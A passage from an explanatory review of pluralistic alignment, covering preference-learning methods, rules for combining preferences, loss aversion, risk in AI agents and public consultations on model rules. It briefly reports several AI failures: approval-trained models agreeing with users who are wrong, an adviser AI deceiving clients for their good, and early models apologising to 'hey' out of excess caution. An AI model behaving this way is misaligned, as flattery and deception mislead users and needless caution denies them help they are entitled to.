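| Trained on all the country's pairs | 62.1% | 60.9% | 62.9% |
| Discarding only | 46.9% | 52.9% | 39.1% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 56.8% | 63.0% |
| Discarding and weighting | 62.7% | 67.7% | 61.4% |
| Discarding and weighting, tuned | 63.4% | 63.4% | 61.8% |

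Most of the improvement in the smaller OpenAssistant model came from using the country's ratings at all. SCPO added about one point on average, and almost nothing with Tülu 3. SCPO's choice of pairs seems to help the OpenAssistant model, because discarding the same number of pairs at random gave 60.3% instead of 63.7%.

Discarding alone did worse than guessing, and the job example suggests why. A general model gives A a 55.3% chance, so a cut-off of 0.5 removes every choice of A. This leaves only the 27% of the majority's choices that favour B, and a model trained on them would learn that the majority prefers B. The tuned version has a cut-off of 0.7, which keeps both kinds of choice. With the tuned T of 1.1, the estimated leads are 1.19 for the majority and −3.81 for the minority, close to the true values of 1 and −4.

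Oh and colleagues also compared the models' scores with national survey answers. Average similarity rose from 83.0 to 89.7 on a scale of 0 to 100, although it fell slightly in Australia. The comparison covered only four countries, which the researchers picked because SCPO had beaten the alternatives there in the first test. They warn that training on a country's average can hide minorities within the country, and that their data is in English, which is not most people's first language in Chile or Mexico.

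The weights make SCPO a poor fit for a group that strongly and sincerely disagrees with everyone else. If the general model gives A a 95% chance of being chosen, each choice of B counts for about a twentieth as much as a mild disagreement would. Asking the same people again would help distinguish sincere disagreement from error.

### Inferring a person's type

Developers can also let the data sort people. In 2024, Sriyash Poddar and colleagues introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which summarizes a person's past choices, c, as a short list of numbers, z. A neural network called an encoder produces a probability distribution q(z|c) over possible lists, and the reward model takes z as an extra input. In the standard form of such methods, training maximizes

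average of log σ(r(y_w, z) − r(y_l, z)) − KL(q(z|c) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards correct predictions of the person's choices. The second keeps the person's list close to a common starting distribution, p(z), unless their choices give a reason to move away from it.

PAL, which Daiwei Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, represents each person as a weighted mix of a few prototypes that it learns from everyone's data. If one prototype scores A 1 point above B and another scores B 4 points above A, a person who is 80% the first and 20% the second is indifferent, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. A new user needs to supply only enough judgments for PAL to estimate their weights.

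In the job example, suppose that a model has already learned the two types and their shares, and that a new person answers several questions like the one about the start-up. Bayes' rule gives the chance that they belong to the strong minority:

| The person's choices | Chance of belonging to the minority |
|---|---|
| None yet | 25% |
| A | 0.8% |
| B | 55% |
| B, B | 82% |
| B, B, B | 94% |

One cautious choice makes it almost certain that a person belongs to the majority, because people in the minority so rarely make one. A bold choice is weaker evidence that someone belongs to the minority, since people in the majority also make one 27% of the time. After three bold choices, the model estimates that the person prefers B by 3.7. A pooled score would have ranked A above B for this person, and a country model might have too.

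The calculation assumes the types are already known, but learning them requires several linked choices from many people. The types may also have little to do with risk. Someone who often chooses the bold answer may be loss tolerant, think that start-ups usually succeed, or like short, confident prose. Wu and Bodhwani caution that a hidden component can predict choices well without matching any stable value or social group. They suggest checking whether it reappears when developers resample the data, whether it predicts answers to new kinds of question, and whether it improves on predictions made from a few simple facts about the person.

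The evidence for these two methods also bears only indirectly on cultural differences. According to Oh and colleagues, the tests have mostly used artificial preferences or choices between images, and the results are averages over users. A method could do well on average while serving people in some countries badly.

### Preferences that differ in strength

A developer may have neither labels nor linked choices. MixDPO, which Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, introduced in January, works with anonymous comparisons and lets the strength of preference vary between them. In DPO's formula, β controls how sharply choices respond to a difference between answers, and it is the same for every comparison. MixDPO replaces it with a distribution, p(β), that the model learns during training:

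Loss = −average of log(average over p(β) of σ(β × Δ))

Δ is the preferred answer's log-ratio minus the rejected answer's, as in DPO. The method draws on mixed logit models, which economists have used since the 1970s to describe consumers who respond differently to the same prices.

Suppose that β is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, and an annotator rejects an answer that the model favours by 50 units of Δ. With a fixed β of 0.1, the model gives this choice a probability of 0.7%, and the loss is 5.0. With the mixture, the probability is 13.5% and the loss is 2.0, because the annotator may have been nearly indifferent. Contradictory choices therefore have less influence on the model.

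Imai and colleagues tested two shapes for p(β), a log-normal and a gamma distribution, on Pythia-2.8B and Llama 3.2 1B. They report that the method improved Pythia's overall performance by 11.2 points over DPO, with the largest gains on datasets where it detected more variation. On PRISM, it also increased the average gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers when each demographic group was weighted equally. A bigger gap is only partial evidence that the model serves small groups better, since the gap can also grow on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

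MixDPO can't represent the disagreement in the job example. Every β is positive, so in the model everyone prefers the same answer and people differ only in how consistently they choose it. To match a 55.3% vote, the model has to score A slightly higher for everyone, including the quarter of people who strongly prefer B. Differences in loss aversion can also lead people to prefer opposite answers. In the earlier choice between a safe answer and a bold one, people with a λ of 0.8 preferred the bold answer and people with a λ of 3 preferred the safe one.

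The learned strengths can also reflect variation in answer length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that this variation can change a fitted scale even when the strength of people's preferences stays the same. A wide p(β) may therefore mean that annotators differ in conviction, or just that the answers differ in length.

### Fitting λ and β to people

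KTO uses the same two weights (λ) and the same β for everyone. Ethayarajh and colleagues invite research on how to find the best formula for each person. Fitting λ and β to individuals or groups would be a natural approach, but it remains a proposal.

The first step would be to measure loss aversion (λ) with text. Researchers could show each annotator pairs of answers in which one is safe and the other is more useful but might be wrong, state the chance of each outcome, and see at what odds the annotator switches between them. Comparisons suit this better than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, which depend on both an annotator's loss aversion and how strict they are.

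A few choices per person give a noisy estimate, so the second step would be to adjust each person's estimate using data from the rest of the group. *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025) does this for gambles. It estimates each participant's risk aversion separately for gains and losses, assuming that everyone's values come from a shared distribution. Some of its gambles affected another participant instead of the person choosing, which resembles an annotator's position. Suppose the typical λ in a group is 1, and the logarithm of λ varies between people about as much as the error in measuring it. Someone whose choices suggest a λ of 3 would then get an estimate of about 1.7, which is halfway between 1 and 3 on a logarithmic scale.

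The third step would be to set λ_U/λ_D to the estimated λ. Whether this works depends heavily on what the labels record. It works if they record whether advice turned out well. The bold answer goes well half the time, so the push on its probability is 0.5 − 0.5λ, which is +0.1 for people with a λ of 0.8 and −1.0 for people with a λ of 3. These pushes are exactly proportional to the values of 10 and −100 that the two groups put on the answer.

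If the labels record approval, they already reflect each person's loss aversion. A model trained only for people with a λ of 3 would learn to avoid the bold answer whatever the weights, because all of them disapprove of it. In a shared model, weighting each group's disapproval by its λ would give loss-averse people more influence. A developer might want that, but measurements of λ can't determine whose view should count for more.

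Fitting β is harder because it applies to changes in probability that annotators never see. Developers would have to train several models for each group, each with a different β, and ask the group which model's answers it prefers.

The closest thing to a test of this proposal comes from robotics. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied robots moving among people, where collisions are rare but serious. They compared two ways of learning from preferences, one that assumes people weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities and one based on prospect theory. When the preferences came from risk-sensitive users, the prospect-theory version learned goals that led to substantially better choices. The experiments are preliminary, and a collision is much easier to recognize as a loss than bad advice from a language model.

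### Country labels or personal histories

A country label is easy to collect, and a model can use it from a user's first message. It also makes the model easier to check, because researchers can compare its answers with a survey of that country. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way. If a model's answers to these questions differ between groups more than people's answers do, it is reproducing stereotypes.

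They also show why a good overall match is weak evidence that a model has learned each group's preferences. If 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size prefer an option, a model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts the overall figure of 50%.

Finer labels, such as age within religion within country, can reduce stereotyping but soon leave too few people in each group. Estimating a small group's preferences partly from data on larger groups helps, as with λ above.

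Individual inference avoids treating a label as an opinion, but it needs data that a new user has not yet supplied. Developers can combine the two by using the country as a starting point and updating it with each choice. In countries X and Y from the earlier example, the chance that a person belongs to the strong minority would change like this:

| What the model knows | Person in X | Person in Y |
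|---|---|---|
| Country only | 12% | 38% |
| Country and one choice of B | 33% | 69% |
| Country and three choices of B | 87% | 97% |

The country label matters a lot at first but little after three choices. Until then, it helps people who are typical of their country and disadvantages those who are not. A bold person in X has to make more bold choices than one in Y before the model identifies them as bold.

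Personal histories also raise privacy concerns. To infer someone's type, a company has to keep a record of their choices, and the inferred type may be more sensitive than the choices themselves. In the American survey described earlier, loss-tolerant people gambled more and had fewer assets, so an estimate of λ that helps a chatbot give suitable advice would also help a casino find customers. Keeping the profile on the user's device would reduce that risk. Asking people directly how cautious they want advice to be would also reduce it, because this requires no history, but a rating of 7 out of 10 may mean different things to different people.

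## Which attitudes a shared model should follow

A developer who knows how groups differ still has to decide whether a shared model should present several views or pick one, how much each person's preference should count, and whether to follow attitudes that may be mistakes. These decisions can reverse the model's advice even when the data stay the same.

### Three answers to one question

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three targets for pluralistic alignment. Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people support. Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a stated perspective. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

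Suppose someone with $10,000 in a savings account asks a chatbot whether to move it into a stock fund. In an imaginary survey, 55% of people would leave the money in savings, 30% would move half and 15% would move all of it.

| Target | What the chatbot does | What a test would check |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the case for all three choices in one reply | Whether the reply covers every choice with real support |
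| Steerable | Hears that the user would hate to lose money, and recommends leaving most of it in savings | Whether the advice fits the stated attitude |
| Distributional | Tells 55% of the people who ask to leave the money, 30% to move half and 15% to move it all | Whether the percentages match the survey |

Matching the percentages makes sense when a model simulates a survey, but it is a strange way to give advice. Someone who asked twice could get opposite recommendations. The survey answers would also reflect misunderstandings about shares, not just attitudes to risk.

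Steering suits advice better, because the person who would bear the loss chooses which attitude the model follows. But a user may not mention their attitude, so the model still needs a default. An Overton reply, which presents the range of reasonable views, avoids a default, though someone has to decide which views to include. And an AI agent that manages the user's money must eventually act on one of them.

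Researchers have studied this last target least. Among 70 works published by October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani found 29 that specified both a target and the people to compare the model with. They counted some works more than once, so their count has 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable and 4 for Overton. None of those four tested whether a model covers the views held in a particular country or subgroup, so there is little evidence on whether a chatbot that presents "both sides" of an issue includes the views that people in Nigeria or Vietnam would recognize.

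The choice of people matters for all three targets. In the American survey described earlier, loss tolerance was much more common in the general sample than among students, so a model that matched one group would misrepresent the other.

### Adding up preferences

A model with one default has to combine people's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that training on pooled labels from unrepresentative contractors already applies a rule for combining preferences, even if nobody chose it. Social choice theory, the study of how to turn many preferences into one decision, offers rules that people can inspect and dispute.

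In the job example, 75% of annotators prefer the cautious answer, A, to the bold one, B, by a margin of 1, and the other 25% prefer B by a margin of 4. If the answer each person likes less is worth 0, A is worth 1 to the majority and B is worth 4 to the minority. If the model gives A with probability q, each person in the majority gets an average value of q, and each person in the minority gets 4(1 − q).

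As before, always giving B produces the highest average value. A max-min rule instead maximizes the value for whichever group is worse off. It does best when both groups get the same:

q = 4(1 − q)

which gives q = 0.8. A proportional rule gives A 75% of the time, because 75% of people prefer it.

Now suppose the developer sets each group's scale to run from 0 to 1, so that B is worth 1 to the minority instead of 4.

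| Rule | Original values | Both scales from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Always B | Always A |
| Max-min | A 80% of the time | A 50% of the time |
| Proportional | A 75% of the time | A 75% of the time |

The choice between the two columns depends on whether anyone can compare how strong different people's preferences are. The evidence for the minority's 4 is how consistently they pick B, but they might just answer more carefully than the majority. Rescaling avoids this problem by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is often false. A student who needs to hear about a grant has more at stake than one who would rather skip the paragraph.

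Rescaling also discards most of what λ measures. In the earlier choice between safe and bold advice, the average favoured the safe answer because the most loss-averse quarter of people strongly disliked the bold one. After rescaling from 0 to 1, the bold answer is worth 1 to three-quarters of people and 0 to the rest, so the average favours the bold answer.

The best-known argument for adding up values is the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. It assumes that each person, and society as a whole, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank options by the sum of individual values. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies the theorem to preference training.

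Max-min violates those axioms because it rates an 80–20 mix of A and B above either answer alone. In expected utility theory, a mix is never better than the best option in it. People who value giving everyone a chance for its own sake will see this as a fault in the axioms. The theorem also suits this subject poorly because many participants in gambling experiments do not obey expected utility theory. It also provides no method for putting two people's values on one scale.

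The job example also shows why Shirali and colleagues' proof about combining values excludes max-min. Adding 1 to both of the minority's values would not change their choices, but the majority would then never be better off than the minority, so max-min would give A every time.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, nevertheless turned it into a training method:

1. Assign each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices.
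2. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Find the group that the language model currently serves worst, adjust the model to raise that group's score, and repeat.

They tested it on Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 playing annotators from two groups, A and B, that had different preferences. The table shows how often each group preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

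| Test | One reward model, ten A for each B | One reward model, equal numbers | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 55%, B 45% | A 56%, B 52% | A 58%, B 60% |
| 2 | A 54%, B 46% | A 54%, B 54% | A 55%, B 56% |
| 3 | A 56%, B 45% | A 56%, B 53% | A 58%, B 56% |

When group B was a small minority, ordinary training left it worse off than no training. MaxMin-RLHF served both groups well, without apparently making group A worse off. However, it seems to have learned from equal numbers of each group, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. The improvement there is between about 1 and 8 points. With only 50 test requests, several of these differences could be due to chance.

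### Proportional shares

A proportional rule avoids comparing strengths of preference, but it requires knowing how many people like each answer best. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to estimate this from anonymous comparisons. With two answers, their rule gives each one as often as people voted for it. In the job example, it would give A 55% of the time instead of 75%, because it treats every vote as a fixed opinion, even though some of the majority's votes for B were random.

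With more than two answers, populations with different preferences can produce the same pairwise comparisons, so the rule uses an upper limit on the share of people who like each answer best. If an answer wins only 30% of votes against its toughest rival, at most 30% of people can like it best. The rule gives each answer a share of the output in proportion to its limit.

Kim and colleagues tested this method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the standard method. But each film's share of the recommendations was at least 49% of its share of first-place rankings, whereas the standard method never recommended some people's favourites. This trade-off is unavoidable because a rule that always picks the majority's winner never recommends anyone else's favourite.

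The results for language models are less clear. When Kim and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on preferences about style, the least-represented group went from 38% to 50% of its proportional share, and the model's overall win rate fell by less than a point. For preferences about expertise, the figure rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers, which adds noise to both results.

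Proportionality need not mean advice by lottery. A developer could keep a small panel of models and show the user what each recommends. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, studied how to condense many people's rankings into a few. They consider three things a panel might preserve:

- how often each answer ranks near the top
- the share of people who prefer one answer to another, for every pair
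- the top choices of any sufficiently large group that agrees on them

A panel can always preserve either the first or the last of these, but for some populations no panel can preserve every pairwise share. A panel can preserve all three together if the answers lie on a line and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Advice that runs from cautious to bold could come close to this, so disagreements about risk may be easier to represent fairly than disagreements with several dimensions.

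### Whose preferences to collect

Developers also favour some people over others when they decide whose ratings to pay for. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, studied a common way to save money, in which an AI model guesses most people's preferences and the developer buys real labels for the rest. They score each person from 0 to 1 by how accurately the labels represent them. If U is that score and w is the person's weight, their method chooses the labels expected to maximize

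sum of w × (U + ε)^ρ / ρ

Here ε is a small constant. At ρ = 1 this is a weighted average, and as ρ becomes very negative it approaches max-min. Ding and colleagues used ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5 in their main tests. With those values, the same small improvement counts about 2.5 times as much for someone at 0.7 as for someone at 0.9.

They obtained labels for 20% of comparisons, prioritizing a chosen group and poorly represented people. The resulting models predicted preferences better than models trained only on AI guesses, closing 75–86% of the gap to models trained only on correct labels. The people and preferences in these tests were imaginary, so it is unclear how much real annotators would add.

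A model's accuracy in representing people is measured on the same scale for everyone, which makes it easy to compare, but it doesn't measure how much an error matters. A model could represent two people equally well while its mistakes lose one of them a few minutes and the other their savings.

### Is loss aversion a preference or a mistake?

All these rules take people's preferences as given. If loss aversion is a mistake, copying it could harm the people whose preferences the model is meant to respect.

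One objection to loss aversion is that it can lead people to refuse bets that are favorable when repeated. Someone with linear value and a λ of 2.25 would refuse an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100 each time it was offered. Accepting 100 independent tosses would earn them 2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of losing money overall. Another objection is that what counts as a loss depends on the reference point. If a fund will leave someone with either $9,000 or $12,000, it should not matter whether an adviser describes those sums as final balances or as changes from $10,000. Oprea's finding that people show apparent loss aversion in tasks without possible losses also suggests that loss aversion is an error, although critics attributed much of the finding to confusion about the instructions.

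However, people make many important choices only once. A person deciding whether to leave a secure job cannot average the result over 100 careers, and someone with few savings may run out of money after the first few losses in a series of favourable bets.

The philosopher Lara Buchak gave a more general defence of caution in the 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*. In Buchak's theory, a gamble with two outcomes is worth

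worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the chance of the best outcome, and the outcomes are measured by their value to the person. With r(p) = p, this is expected utility. With r(p) = p², an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 25. Buchak argues that a person's goals and beliefs leave open how much they should care about a guaranteed minimum compared with a chance of something better, so rational people can settle this differently.

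The economist Maurice Allais published a test in 1953 that shows what the theory can explain. In the last column, r(p) = p² and the value of a prize is the square root of its amount in millions.

| Option | Prize | Value in Buchak's theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million for certain | 1.000 |
| 2 | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing | 0.992 |
| 3 | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 0.012 |
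| 4 | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 0.022 |

Most people prefer option 1 to option 2 and option 4 to option 3. Expected utility theory doesn't allow both preferences, because switching from option 1 to 2 or from option 3 to 4 gives up the same 11% chance of $1 million for the same 10% chance of $5 million. Buchak's theory allows both, because option 1 has a much better worst outcome than option 2, while options 3 and 4 have the same worst outcome.

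This supports caution about bad outcomes, but not loss aversion as prospect theory defines it. Buchak's formula has no reference point, so it does not justify changing a choice when an adviser describes the same final sums differently. An adviser could therefore present the choice both ways. There is good reason to respect the person's refusal of the fund if they refuse it each time, but if their answer changes, neither answer reliably shows what they want.

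Loss tolerance deserves the same scrutiny, because Americans with low scores on reasoning questions often accepted unfavourable bets. A model that corrected people only when they were too cautious would miss those mistakes.

### When the model acts for someone

An AI agent that books, buys or invests for someone has to weigh risks for them. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, describes two imaginary people, Nate and Kate, who like the same restaurant best and agree that they have a 50% chance of getting a table. Nate would take the chance, while Kate would rather book somewhere mediocre. An assistant that books for them has to account for their attitudes to risk as well as their taste in food.

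The report describes two ways to design such agents. A proxy copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that the developer sets or tightly limits. Both have parallels in human professions, since a personal assistant mostly follows the client's instructions, while a lawyer also answers to professional standards.

A proxy agent, which follows its user's own attitude to risk, suits a restaurant booking, where a mistake spoils one dinner. The case for limiting the risks an agent takes gets stronger as the possible loss grows and as more of it falls on other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues also warn that reckless agents could expose developers to legal and moral liability, or cause harm for which nobody is accountable. Developers therefore have their own reasons to make agents cautious, and that caution may deny users gains they would have wanted.

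### Fairness norms and a fixed floor

Someone who turns down a good bet gives up their own expected gain, but acting on a fairness norm often harms other people. When participants in the 16-city experiment punished generous contributors, for example, the targets lost more than the punishers did. Should a chatbot help members of a housing cooperative fine a neighbour whose extra work made everyone else look lazy?

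Outsiders may misunderstand such a norm, as they easily could with the refusals of generous offers in New Guinea, and this is a reason to hesitate before calling it an error. But some of the punishment of generous people looked like revenge, and a person can want revenge without believing that generosity deserves a fine. In disagreements over whether a lottery winner should share, by contrast, there may be no mistake to correct, because egalitarians and libertarians can both be consistent and well informed.

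In a 2025 paper, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the idea that alignment means matching preferences. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe the proposal as having the people affected negotiate standards for an AI system to follow. On this view, the cooperative should ask which rules all its members, including the neighbour, could accept.

Kazeev and Phan object that people with harmful values could negotiate harmful standards. They want AI to follow people's aspirations instead of their flaws, which requires minimum standards that stay fixed when a model adapts to local values. A model should try to solve the user's problem competently while staying accurate, honest and lawful. Within those limits, they leave a wide range of value trade-offs to users and cultures.

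Kazeev and Phan's strongest argument is that approval is a poor guide to what people want on reflection. People say they want accurate answers, but models trained for approval learn to agree with users who are wrong. Kazeev and Phan are equally wary of models that deceive people for their own good. An AI adviser that exaggerated a fund's prospects to overcome a client's fear of losses would breach the minimum standard of honesty, even if the client became richer.

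Their broader claim, that human preferences often lead societies to fail, is harder to apply to a chatbot, because the history of failed states bears only indirectly on questions such as whether a saver should hold shares.

The floor also leaves most of these questions open. Honest, lawful advice is compatible with a λ of 0.8 or 3, and with a rule that fines generous neighbours, where the law allows such a rule.

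Pluralists can reply that somebody still has to set the floor. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the useful question is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what tradeoffs. Developers, users and people affected by a system have different interests, and LaCroix thinks institutions must keep managing those conflicts and let affected communities challenge the results. If the floor were permanent, communities could not challenge the part of the results it fixed.

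The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Kazeev and Phan accept that leading pluralist proposals already include limits, and Wu and Bodhwani's Overton target covers only views with human support. They disagree mainly about whether limits or pluralism should come first. Accuracy is the strongest candidate for a fixed requirement, because people need correct odds to act on their attitude to risk, whatever it is.

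### Asking the public

Companies have begun to ask outsiders how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, invited Americans to write and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 people took part and contributed 1,127 statements. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had not discussed or read about generative AI.

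The organizers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their votes, then multiplied the groups' rates of agreement with each statement. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scored 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. Multiplying gives a small group as much influence as a large one, so a majority cannot outvote it, but this method also removes the questions on which people most need a decision. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* lists two conflicting statements that failed for lack of consensus, one prioritizing the common good and the other individual liberty.

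About half the ideas in the public's constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. Anthropic trained a small model on each version, and people found the two models equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias on a standard test, and the two had similar political leanings.

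The weight that the training data put on harmlessness mattered more than Anthropic expected. It was too high at first, so early versions of both models answered "hey" with an apology for their harmful previous responses. Anthropic's researchers then reduced it. This meant that staff decided how cautiously one of the models would apply rules the public had written.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a consultation with about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, roughly a third of whom were in the United States. Participants ranked four answers to each of up to 20 requests rather than writing general rules. OpenAI then asked a model to rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. They differed most on political and sexual content and on criticism of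 conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

OpenAI considered changes based on these disagreements, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. It did not check the final proposals with participants, and it acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone. The 80% figure is also slightly inflated, because the model that applied the rules had learned from human preferences.

In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the reasons behind people's rankings, with around 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. They also made a condensed version that keeps up to four compatible criteria per request, and they acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views. In a follow-up test, both versions matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons, but they matched individual choices only a little over 60% of the time.

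The way participants are recruited can bias a vote. In an update on its grants for experiments in democratic input, OpenAI reports that some teams found people recruited online more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behave. Most teams also struggled to reach people with limited internet access.

Anthropic has since tried discussion instead of voting, and *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes its talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Such discussions can reveal why people hold a view, but they do not show how many people share it, and the company remains free to decide what to do next. One participant told Scientific American that everyone at the meeting was keen to listen, but that it was unclear what would happen to the information afterwards.
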